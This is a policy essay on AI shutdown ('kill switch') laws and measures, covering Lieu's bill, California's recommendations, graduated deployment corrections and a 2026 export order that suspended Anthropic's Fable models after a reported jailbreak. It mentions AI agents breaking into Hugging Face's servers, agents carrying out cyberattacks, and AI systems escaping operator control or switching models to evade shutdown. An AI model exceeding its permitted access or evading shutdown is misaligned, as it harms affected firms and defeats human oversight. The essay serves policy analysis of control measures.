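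A developer can sometimes act against a particular misinformation campaign. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting. ElevenLabs, whose software had produced the voice, suspended the account responsible, but news of the suspension came three days after the primary. The suspension could prevent a repeat, though the account's owner could switch to another company or to an open-weight voice model.

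### What a bill would have to change

Graduated measures are most useful when the harm depends on a service that one developer runs. The table applies this to the main present-day harms that critics raise.

| Present-day harm | What a developer could do | Main limit | Other legal tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes from a hosted chatbot | Disable the capability or suspend accounts | Images already made keep circulating | The EU ban; removal on request |
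| Sexual deepfakes from a private computer | Nothing, once someone has the weights | The developer has no access to the machine | Criminal law and removal, after publication |
| A harmful change in a chatbot's behaviour | Return to an earlier version | Staff have to recognise the change | Consumer and liability law |
| Political misinformation | Suspend accounts that run a campaign | People can switch tools, and much of it is legal | Narrow election and fraud laws |
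| Discrimination by automated decisions | Withdraw or correct the system | The pattern may be invisible in any single decision | Anti-discrimination law |

For deepfakes made with hosted models, the most important change to Lieu's bill would be a new trigger, which could let officials order a company to disable a capability or suspend accounts when its service was producing unlawful intimate images on a large scale. The trigger shouldn't permit a full shutdown, because X was able to stop the flood of public images while leaving the rest of Grok running. The bill would also need to require companies to act within a fixed time after learning of the abuse, because it currently requires only that they be able to act.

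The bill's coverage would also have to change, because a company can build an undressing website on a cheap model without coming near the thresholds for training cost and revenue. A test based on what a service does or how many people use it would fit this harm much better. The catastrophic-risk provisions could keep their higher thresholds, so that small image services wouldn't have to run drills meant for frontier laboratories.

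Congress should leave political misinformation out of any new trigger, except for fraud and lies about when or how to vote, which the Supreme Court has suggested governments have more room to regulate. Including other political misinformation would expose the bill to the kind of challenge that defeated AB 2839 and give officials a reason to interfere with speech they dislike.

Even for sexual deepfakes, a separate law is probably the better choice. The EU's approach requires safeguards before a provider offers an image generator, which could have prevented much of what happened on X in January. Under a broader shutdown bill, officials would still act only after noticing that the images were already spreading.

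## Can a large model be shut down, and at what cost?

A developer can quickly stop a model on its own servers, but a large commercial model usually runs elsewhere too. Cloud companies host copies of it, customers build agents on it, and it may have dozens of fine-tuned versions.

The speeds in this table are estimates based on how such systems work, not measured times.

| What has to stop | Does a shutdown reach it? | How quickly | Who has to cooperate |
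|---|---|---|---|
| A training run | Yes | Minutes | The developer, and sometimes the company that rents it the machines |
| The developer's own inference servers | Yes | Minutes to hours | The developer's staff |
| Copies that a cloud partner hosts | Yes, if the partner acts | Hours, or longer without a prior agreement | The partner |
| Agents already at work | It stops their next steps, but not programs they have started elsewhere | Minutes for the model, unpredictable for the rest | The developer, its customers and the owners of affected computers |
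| Fine-tuned versions | Only those on servers the developer or a partner controls | Minutes to days, depending on the records | The developer, partners and customers who hold copies |
| Published or stolen weights | No | Perhaps never | Whoever runs each copy, or the company that rents them chips |

Training is the easiest stage to stop, because no customer depends on an unfinished model. Developers save the weights at regular intervals, so they can halt a run and later resume from the last saved copy. If a $100 million run takes 100 days, a halt wastes about $1 million of computing a day, or less if the developer finds other work for the chips. But anyone with access to the saved weights can still run them, so a developer that halts training because the model looks dangerous also has to restrict access to the weights.

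Once a model is in service, "shutdown" can mean several things. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early plan for dealing with released models that turn out to be dangerous, includes withdrawing the model from the market, cutting power to the machines that host it, and destroying it. Withdrawal is usually enough. Cutting the power may also stop unrelated services on the same machines. If the government ordered the shutdown, Congressman Ted Lieu's federal bill would require the company to preserve the model's weights, so the company could not destroy the model. Investigators need the weights, but while the company keeps them, someone could steal a dangerous model.

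### Copies in other companies' hands

Some cloud companies only rent machines to a developer, whose own staff can stop the model. Others sell access to the model as part of their own service, and their staff may have to stop it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommended that developers take particular care when partners have access to the weights, and make sure these partners adopt the same emergency procedures. Without such an agreement, the developer might spend the first hours of an emergency looking for somebody at the cloud company with permission to help.

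OpenAI made a similar point to California's governor in October 2026, according to *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. OpenAI argued that the law should divide shutdown duties among developers, computing providers and the businesses that deploy models, based on what each controls. Lieu's bill may already do some of this, because a cloud company that runs another firm's model, sells access to it and earns at least $500 million a year from it appears to meet the bill's definition of a covered company.

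Shutting down agents also depends on customers. If the developer stops the model, it stops every customer's agents, including those doing useful work. A customer with one faulty agent can often do better by revoking its passwords or cutting its network connection, but few customers seem to have practised this. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the data security software company Kiteworks, which found that 79 percent of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. That result suits Kiteworks' business. The survey question also sets a high standard, because a firm that could revoke an agent's password but had never rehearsed doing so would be counted in the 79 percent.

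The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan bill from September 2026, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for controlling agents. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who supports it, complained that nobody could see the agents running in American networks or verify who had built them. A developer's ability to shut down its own model doesn't solve that problem, since an agent may use any of several companies' models.

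The largest AI models don't fit on a phone. A phone app that uses one sends its requests to a server, and the app's AI features stop working when the server does. Shutting down AI in general would be harder. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI is on phones, laptops and networks, and that somebody would have to find all of it first.

The main difficulty with fine-tuned versions is keeping track of them. A fault in the original model may also be present in the versions built from it, so the developer needs a list of them all. Withdrawing one version may be enough if the fine-tuning caused the fault. OpenAI struggled to complete such a list after the Hugging Face break-in, even though it was dealing with a research model that had no customers.

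A developer can't shut down copies of a model whose weights have been published or stolen. O'Brien and colleagues left open models out of their framework because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". A very large model needs several expensive chips to run, so a cloud company could cut off a customer who was running a dangerous copy on rented machines, if it knew about the copy. Cutting off the customer is easier to justify when the weights were stolen than when they were published, because a thief has no right to the copy. Someone who owns enough chips can run the model without a cloud company.

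### Steps short of a full shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues sorted their "deployment corrections" into five groups. A developer could restrict particular users, limit how often people use the model, disable capabilities, forbid some applications, or shut the model down. Lieu's bill probably draws on this work, since it refers to a "graduated deployment-corrections framework".

The right measure depends on the harm. Limiting the number of requests slows down someone producing thousands of fake news articles, but does little against someone who needs one answer about making a weapon. The paper suggests filtering the model's output in the second case. Taking away an agent's access to the web or to other software reduces what it can do, while people can still use the chatbot for homework.

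A developer can also keep a list of trusted users who retain access when everyone else loses it. In one of the paper's imagined cases, a company raises the limit on how many requests customers can make each hour. This makes agents much more useful, but some people use them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services and energy firms. It then spends several months identifying the culprits and adding safeguards before raising the limit again.

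The large developers proposed similar measures in 2026. OpenAI told California that no single button works for every AI system, and that an emergency might call for stopping training, isolating an agent, revoking its access to tools or suspending a service. Anthropic proposed "circuit breakers" that could contain a problem at the level of a single agent, customer or deployment, or of the whole model. Both companies have commercial reasons to avoid a full shutdown, but the case for smaller steps doesn't depend on those reasons.

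Suppose a company sees signs that agents using its model are breaking into other firms. If the signs are right, the agents will do $100 million of damage. Disabling the model's network tools would prevent 70 percent of that damage and cost customers $2 million, while a full shutdown would prevent all of it and cost customers $20 million. Disabling the tools is better than doing nothing if the chance that the signs are right is above about 3 percent. A full shutdown is better than doing nothing if that chance is above 20 percent, but it is better than disabling the tools only if the chance is above 60 percent, because it prevents another $30 million of damage but costs customers another $18 million.

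These figures are invented, but they show why a company that can take smaller steps can act on weaker evidence. A full shutdown becomes easier to justify as the possible damage grows. If the damage could reach $1 billion, the 60 percent would fall to 6 percent. A company would also have more reason to stop everything if it couldn't tell which capability was causing the trouble.

Some attacks move too fast for people to meet before responding. O'Brien and colleagues suggested triggering some restrictions automatically and leaving others to people, who can respond to problems that the automatic rules miss. An automatic rule needs a threshold, and a low one will interrupt service for innocent customers. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which builds on this framework, adds that none of these measures will work unless companies set such thresholds and monitor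 their models continuously. This is consistent with what happened in 2026, when noticing an incident took longer than stopping it.

### Who loses when a model disappears

Companies have withdrawn models before. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it. They worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as more businesses built products on them.

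A sudden shutdown would disrupt many of those businesses. An online shop might lose its automated customer service, and a software company might find that its main product no longer worked. Some of their customers would leave. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a switch could itself cause economic harm if someone triggered it too aggressively or without clear standards. But he also thought that clear rules would make businesses more willing to invest in AI.

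Shutting down a model is more serious when critical infrastructure relies on it. O'Brien and colleagues warned that in some industries a shutdown could kill people. The risk depends on what the model is used for. If a hospital uses it to draft letters, doctors can write their own for a week. But if the hospital uses it to decide which emergency patients to see first, and has reduced its staff accordingly, even an hour without it could endanger patients. SB 1047 and Lieu's bill both mention the danger to infrastructure, but neither would require the hospital to prepare for a shutdown.

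Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, expects smaller companies to suffer most because they are more likely to depend on the same few frontier models, while larger ones can afford to use a range. That seems plausible, though he offers no figures. A small firm may have written all its instructions for one model and tested its product only with that one. Another developer's model may respond differently to the same instructions, so the firm would have to retest its product before offering it to customers. A large bank can pay people to do this in advance, but its total loss could still be much greater because it may have built AI into far more of its work.

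Customers would also need another provider. If one of the largest developers suddenly shut down its model, many of its customers would send their requests to the same two or three rivals, which might not have enough spare chips. A firm's backup could therefore fail even if it had worked in a test, because thousands of other firms would need it at the same time.

### Notice, backups and drills

Lieu's bill requires companies to notify users, but the notice would come only after a government order, when users may already have lost the service. Longer notice would help them, but it would also give a dangerous model more time to do damage. It is more useful to warn customers much earlier, in the contract. O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to establish with customers in advance that they might restrict or withdraw a model, and to define fallbacks for them, particularly where safety is at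 stake. Doing this also shows a developer which customers to contact first in a shutdown.

Those customers could fall back on a simpler system or on people. People are the safest backup for many critical tasks because a software fault doesn't affect them, but they are expensive and forget skills they don't use. An electricity company that plans to return to manual control needs staff who have operated the grid manually in the last few months.

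Going back to an earlier version of a model is cheaper. OpenAI did this in 2025 when it withdrew an overly flattering version of ChatGPT. Storing old weights costs very little, and stopping the new model frees chips to run the old one. But the old version may have the same fault, so O'Brien and colleagues suggested withdrawing previous versions too when it isn't clear that going back would help.

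Keeping the service running for a few trusted customers is not always safe either. In another of the paper's imagined cases, a company discovers that people are tricking its model into revealing how to make an airborne form of rabies. The company decides against keeping access for approved customers because attackers could break into their accounts. It withdraws the model completely and moves the most critical customers to less capable systems or human operators.

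A business can make some of these preparations itself. Guccione recommends listing where it uses AI, which supplier each process relies on, and what data and systems are connected. He and Barlet advise planning for the loss of the service, and Barlet suggests lining up an alternative supplier. But if an agent was doing damage because of its instructions rather than a fault in the model, switching automatically to another company's model would let it carry on. Automatic switching therefore suits a translation service better than an agent with access to bank accounts.

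Under California's November 2026 recommendations, licensed independent bodies would turn state standards into testing procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News. They would test and verify models during training and development as well as after release, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported. Testing before release should reveal problems while a model can still be shut down at little cost.

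Testing a switch on a model already in use is harder, since a complete test would cause the same disruption as a real shutdown. Inspectors could stop the model in one data centre or for a small group of volunteers. This would show whether the command works, but not whether the company knows where all its copies are. To check that, they could ask for an inventory without warning, or call the cloud partner in the middle of the night to see whether anyone answers. A good drill would also measure how long critical customers take to move to their backups.

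According to Al Bayan, the same recommendations treat a full shutdown as a last resort. A shutdown will not reach copies on independent outside servers, however often it is rehearsed.

### Could an attacker use the switch?

Six days after Lieu introduced his bill, a group of lawyers and technologists criticized it in the Washington Examiner. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a switch would not solve the problem that worries its supporters, and would "invite new risks and dangers" for critical infrastructure. One such danger is that an enemy, such as a hostile government, could use the switch to disrupt hospitals, banks and power companies. Stopping the AI model they all use might be easier than attacking each of them separately.

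How much a law adds to the danger of an intruder misusing shutdown controls depends on the kind of switch it requires. Every company that runs a model can already stop servers and suspend accounts, and someone who took over the right administrator's account could misuse those controls today. A legal duty could make such an attack worse by encouraging the company to combine scattered controls so that a few people can stop everything quickly, since an intruder could then do the same.

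The company can reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve a full shutdown, keeping the controls separate from its ordinary network, and practising restarts. Each extra approval delays a genuine shutdown, so it makes sense to require more approvals for stopping the whole model than for suspending one account. The attacker also gains less from a shutdown than from stealing the weights, because the company can turn the model back on. Restoring service limits the harm to an online shop more than the harm to a hospital patient who needed the system during the outage.

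The objection is much stronger against a control that a government could operate remotely. Such a control would need a connection into every large developer's systems, and a corrupt official or someone with a stolen password might then stop several companies' models at once. Lieu's bill and Senator John Kennedy's both leave the controls with the company's own staff.

A smaller weakness is that someone could forge a shutdown order. Employees would have a strong reason to obey quickly, since defying a real order could cost up to $20 million a day, and Lieu's draft doesn't explain how a company should check that an order is genuine. Any final rule should include a secure channel and a call back to a known official, which together would prevent most forgeries.

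Inspections also produce information useful to attackers. A regulator holding every large developer's shutdown plans and test results would know which procedures had failed and who could authorise a shutdown. Under Lieu's bill, nonpublic information that companies submit is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, but hackers could still steal it. Regulators could keep less of it, or read the most sensitive parts at the company's offices.

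The Washington Examiner article, in the extract published by the University of Florida, favors rules on rigorous testing, secure design and resilience instead of a shutdown requirement. Those are good policies, but a legislature can require them and a shutdown capability. Hospitals and banks that can manage without a model for a day are safer whether the developer, an official or a hacker turns it off.

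### When the most dangerous copy is out of reach

*Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, supported the bill but pointed out that exempting copies outside a developer's control did nothing about the danger, because nobody could stop an open model if the world ever needed to.

A rule with this gap can also reward companies for publishing a model's weights, because they then have no shutdown duty for the copies other people run, while a company that keeps its weights private must maintain controls over every copy. The saving is probably too small to persuade a company to publish a valuable model, but it would still be odd for a safety law to demand the least of developers when a mistake is hardest to undo. Rules on what a company must check before publishing weights, and on how well it must protect unpublished ones, would address the problem more directly.

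How useful the capability is despite the gap depends on whether someone is deliberately causing harm. A criminal who loses access to a hosted model can move to an open one, so a shutdown only delays him unless the hosted model was much better. But if an agent running on the developer's servers causes damage by accident, stopping the model there prevents the agent from doing more, even if other copies of the model exist elsewhere. Lieu cited this kind of case when he urged Congress to pass his bill.

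The fact that one model can't be shut down can even be a reason to shut down another. In the rabies example, people had used a leaked rival model to work out how to defeat the safeguards on the company's own, more capable model. Nobody could recall the leaked model, but the company stopped people from getting the dangerous information from its own model by withdrawing it.

The gap makes the duty harder to justify on cost. The earlier example assumed that the ability to shut down a model would prevent half the damage from a $1 billion incident, so the duty broke even at a 1 percent yearly chance of one. If only a fifth of the expected damage came from copies the developer could stop, that ability would prevent a tenth of the total, and the break-even chance would rise to 5 percent. These bills should therefore do much less about criminals using open models than about accidents inside the largest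 AI companies.

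## Who should be able to order a shutdown

Somebody has to decide when to shut down a model, even if the company can do it within minutes. Senator John Kennedy's bill would leave that decision to the company. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. California's November report proposes giving state officials a similar power, although CalMatters describes the power as applying only when a company refuses to contain its system.

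Klaassen and Frazier (2026) write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who can order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it is justified. In June 2026 the US government had to answer all three questions without a shutdown law. It sent one company a letter, and within hours nobody in the world could use two of the most capable AI models.

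### Leaving it to the company

A developer's staff usually know more about its model than anyone else. They can read the activity records and know which customers depend on the service. They can also act on suspicion, whereas an official may need evidence that would persuade a judge. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both halted their cyber tests without waiting for an order.

Under Kennedy's approach, officials also couldn't threaten a shutdown to get something else from a company, because they would have no power to order one. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that Lieu's bill was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" or to cause unanticipated problems.

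The danger is that the company would be judging its own product. Governor Gavin Newsom accused President Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse" by leaving AI regulation to the companies, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A company could misjudge its product without being dishonest. OpenAI's on-call team let a suspicious test continue in late June, even though no customer would have noticed a halt. If stopping a model would cost millions of dollars a day, staff would have a much stronger reason to decide that an odd result is harmless.

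In an essay published days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strict safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way to get round some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about it, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

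On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said publicly that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and claimed that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the fault or withdraw the model.

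Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputed how serious the jailbreak was. It said the technique had identified some software vulnerabilities and produced code to exploit one. It also said every other model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but if it is correct, the order removed a model for an ability that customers could still get from Anthropic's competitors.

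The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Fortune (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also refused harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, computing power for government testing, and faster warnings about serious jailbreaks. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure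 Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

These commitments may all be sensible, but Anthropic made them while its best products were unavailable. A company in that position will agree to a lot to get its service back, so the power to order a shutdown matters even if officials seldom use it.

Customers had no warning. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Anthropic's models, told a court that losing access was making its business less viable. CEPA, a Washington think tank concerned with European security, argued that the order had hurt the cyber defenders it was supposed to help, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. Lawyers warned British businesses in Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* that relying on foreign technology was becoming inherently risky if another government could cut it off with a letter.

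### Did the Commerce Department have the power?

The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it send a company an "is informed" letter. Such a letter immediately requires a licence for a particular export, without public consultation. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of this letter unprecedented, and the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) described it as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

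Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce had cited a military-intelligence regulation that applies to users from specified countries, including Russia and China. Yet the order covered foreigners of every nationality, and the department didn't explain which military-intelligence uses it feared.

It is also unclear whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. The law can treat technology shared with a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country, but only if the technology is controlled and the company has *released* it. A Fable user never sees the weights or the source code. The government could reply that users can use a model's answers to train a copycat, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay finds this unconvincing because the same rules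 exclude finished software from deemed exports, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests a better argument for the government. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers could contain such information about cyberattacks. But Commerce restricted the models as a whole, so this argument would justify the order only if Anthropic's filters couldn't block the dangerous answers. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considered the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. The Harvard essay is more sceptical and calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain".

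Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Legion brought the first legal challenge on 23 June, arguing in part that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from the president's emergency economic powers. The Harvard essay links that protection to the First Amendment. However, the protection is in a different statute from the one Commerce cited, so it may not have helped Legion much. Export law has its own exception for widely distributed software, which the essay describes as a plausible defence for Anthropic.

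The free-speech objection would also depend on why an official ordered a shutdown. Stopping a chatbot because of its answers would take information away from people who want to read it, so a court should examine such an order much more closely than one aimed at an agent's actions, such as breaking into computers.

The objection about procedure is stronger. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, which made the accusation hard to answer. American courts do let officials act before a hearing in an emergency. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court allowed a city to seize food it believed was rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards. The fairness of shutting down an AI model before a hearing therefore depends largely on the quality of the hearing afterwards. Export law offers little protection here, because the 2018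 act exempts the department's decisions from the court review that most federal agencies face. A challenger mainly has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

### Is this an argument for a statute?

Rozenshtein thinks Congress should write a law. He argues that if the federal government is going to switch frontier models on and off, it needs "meaningful standards and a defined process". On this view, it is too late to oppose Lieu's bill on the grounds that it would create a dangerous power, because the government has already used such a power with fewer restrictions. Anthropic objected to the order but similarly accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law.

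Opponents can draw the opposite lesson from the same events. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models. When the export order arrived, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable cyber abilities. This doesn't prove that the order was retaliation, but it gives people who distrust the government a good reason to oppose giving it a clearer power to order shutdowns. Legal uncertainty also gave Anthropic one advantage, because the government had to consider that it might lose in court.

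Lieu's bill would probably not have authorised the June order. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have needed a covered incident to issue it, and the bill excludes red-teaming and other structured tests from that category. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by testing the model, and nobody reported that it had caused deaths or financial damage. Fable had not concealed anything from its developer. A user got round the model's safety restrictions, though someone might argue that the model had altered them itself.

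The bill looks better than its critics suggest because its trigger is narrower than the power Commerce has already claimed. The Secretary can update the bill's definitions each year, but not the definition of a covered incident.

Lieu's bill would add a power without removing the old one. It doesn't make its procedure the only way to shut down a model, so Commerce could still send another export letter if Homeland Security lacked grounds for an order. A statute would do more against misuse if it also stopped the government from using export law against ordinary customers of a hosted model, or required the same findings and appeals whichever power the government used. Without such a clause, the events of June 2026 are a fairly weak argument for the bill.

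Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology think tank, published a more ambitious plan on the day Lieu introduced his bill. He wants an independent agency to assess dangerous models, and a separate emergency power to act on its findings. He worries that industry could capture the agency, but thinks the existing arrangement is worse, because a report from one company led the government to withdraw another's product with no independent check. Amazon was both a major investor in Anthropic and one of its computing suppliers, which complicated its position.

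Leaders of the agency Rasser proposes would serve fixed, staggered terms. The agency would get its money from Congress instead of industry fees, and would use several competing outside evaluators. These arrangements would make it harder for a president or a company to control the agency, though both could still influence it. The government's existing testing centre, which he wants to build on, has only about 30 staff.

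### When a state steps in

California's recommendations address a different worry, that the federal government may do nothing. An administration that is friendly with a developer, or opposed to regulation in general, might never order a shutdown even when there is good evidence for one. A second authority would then be useful. California is also a practical choice because some of the largest AI companies have their headquarters there.

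State officials have political interests too. Newsom presented the recommendations during a visit to Washington, and CalMatters noted that he was widely expected to run for president. That same week, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. The lawsuit may well be justified, but a state that could both sue a company and shut down its product would have a lot of influence over a settlement.

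The legal objection is that one state would be deciding for the whole country. California Political Review's *AI Kill-Switch Folly* (2026) argues that California may deal with harm to Californians but may not redesign a product used everywhere. Courts can strike down even a neutral state law under the Constitution's Commerce Clause if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefit. The article adds that the Trump administration has a Justice Department task force to sue states on this theory.

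California's position is stronger than the article suggests. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork in the state unless the pigs were housed to certain standards, even if they were raised elsewhere. A requirement to keep a working shutdown capability looks somewhat similar, since it is also a condition for doing business in the state. A shutdown order is harder to defend because a full shutdown would take a model away from customers in Ohio, whereas the pork law left farmers free to sell noncompliant pork in other states.

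California could order a company to block only Californian users. This order would be the easiest to defend in court, and it would be more practical than the June order because companies can estimate a user's location much more easily than they can verify nationality. But it would not stop an agent attacking computers from a server in Texas, which is the kind of emergency that worries the state most.

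Other states could also copy California. If any one of them could stop a model nationwide, the most cautious or most hostile state would decide for everybody. If ten states each had an independent 2 percent chance of ordering a mistaken shutdown in a given year, the chance of at least one mistake that year would be about 18 percent. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework, or at least to treat it as a floor that states can exceed. A floor makes sense for testing and reporting, but for shutdown orders Congress would need to decide whether a state could still stop a model after the federal government had examined the same evidence and left it running.

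### Acting before an incident

Lieu's bill would require the Secretary to wait for an incident, while the California report would let officials act on compelling evidence of danger. The June order was also preventive, since Anthropic knew of no harm from the jailbreak.

A preventive shutdown order can save lives that a later one can't, but officials will make more mistakes. Suppose they receive 20 alarming reports a year, and only one describes a real impending catastrophe. Their experts recognise a real threat nine times out of ten, and wrongly believe one in ten of the false reports. On average, officials would order 0.9 justified shutdowns a year and 1.9 unjustified ones, so about two-thirds of their orders would be mistakes. If an independent check cut the false-alarm rate from 10 percent to 2 percent without missing more real threats, about 70 percent of the orders would be justified.

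It may be right to order shutdowns early even if many of them prove to be mistakes. If the real threat would kill thousands of people, two unnecessary shutdowns might be acceptable in order to stop it. The harm from a mistaken shutdown also depends on how long it lasts. If the harm to customers rises evenly with time, a three-day shutdown does a sixth as much damage as an 18-day one. It therefore makes sense to let officials act early for a few days, and to require stronger evidence before they extend the order.

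Allowing shutdown orders only after an incident protects companies better, because officials have to point to something that has happened. But an order after the Hugging Face break-in would have come too late to stop it. The protection is weaker if something minor can count as an incident, as in Lieu's bill.

Rasser's plan falls between the two. For an acute threat, the agency would spend up to 72 hours checking the specific claim and could then impose a temporary order, which would lapse unless the agency issued a written determination within 30 days. Rasser defends the 72 hours by noting that the agency would already have tested the model before release. Still, OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours, so an agency that took three days to respond would have acted too late to prevent it. A 30-day limit would also have allowed a longer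 suspension than the one in June. The greater improvement is in the choice of measure, because Rasser would respond to a narrow jailbreak with a patch and monitoring.

### Comparing the safeguards

The table compares the June order with the main proposals. Kennedy's bill isn't in it, because it gives officials no power that would need safeguards.

| Safeguard | June 2026 export order | AI Kill Switch Act | California recommendations | Rasser's proposal |
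|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | A national-security concern, with no details in the letter | A finding that a covered incident has occurred | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control | An emergency review, then independent validation |
| **Proportionality** | A ban on access for all foreign nationals | Action proportionate to the incident | The least restrictive measure that removes the threat | Measures ranging from a patch to an emergency order |
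| **Time limit** | No fixed end; lifted after 18 days | None | Officials must lift the order once the danger has passed | The order lapses if the agency misses its deadlines |
| **Courts** | Limited review under export law | The company can go to the appeals court within 60 days | The company can seek a temporary injunction | Judicial review |
| **Account afterwards** | Confidential letter, later published by Bloomberg | Report to Congress, with no deadline | Investigation by the state's emergency office | Unclassified findings and review by Congress's audit office |

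California's requirement to lift an order once the danger has passed is better than Lieu's silence on the subject, but the officials who issued the order would presumably decide when that had happened. A fixed expiry date would be a stronger safeguard, because officials would have to justify extending the order and the company wouldn't have to prove that its model had become safe.

A weakness of Lieu's bill is that only the company can appeal an order, though nothing in the bill prevents the judges from suspending the order while they hear the appeal. In June, Anthropic preferred to negotiate, and a customer sued instead. A developer that needs government contracts, or expects to need approval for its next model, may prefer not to fight even an order it considers unlawful. Letting seriously affected customers appeal would make court review depend less on one company's willingness to do so.

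The bill Anthropic drafted goes further by requiring the government to go through a court before stopping a model. This is the best protection against a politically motivated order, and it might work for a model that is dangerous but not yet causing harm. During a fast attack, however, it could delay the shutdown by critical hours. A judge could instead review the order within a day or two after it takes effect.

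Lieu's report to Congress would have to describe the Secretary's finding, the company concerned and each action ordered. This would help legislators notice if orders kept falling on the administration's critics. Without a deadline, they might learn about the first order long after the company had given in. A short public version, released within a few days and without sensitive technical details, would be more useful.

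### What an order can reach

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) criticise existing proposals for concentrating on who should decide to shut down a model and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* examines what would happen if the government had to cut the electricity to a system that had escaped its operator's control, and concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do this quickly. Officials might not know where the system was running, and in two recent events data centres continued on backup power after losing their grid connection. If a company refused to act, the government would realistically have to go to court.

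In June, Anthropic disagreed with the Commerce Department's order but complied within hours, so the department didn't face this problem. A profitable company with an office, a bank account and lawyers will usually comply. The daily fines in Lieu's bill would add to the pressure, but they are little use against a company that wants to stop its model but has lost control of it.

An order could also shut down a model without stopping the agent that uses it. In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the University of Florida law professor Thinh Nguyen points out that if one company's model stops responding, the program that runs the agent, called a harness, can send its requests to another company's model. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee success. That is true, but many harnesses use a single supplier, and cutting off that supplier would stop or at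 least delay their agents.

If an agent does switch between companies' models, officials would need several companies to block it at about the same time. The emergency power in Lieu's bill is a poor fit for this, because it lets the Secretary give orders to the company "at issue" in an incident that has already occurred. The Secretary could ask a rival whose model the agent might use next to block the agent's accounts, but that rival has had no incident, so the bill does not clearly let the Secretary order it to do so.
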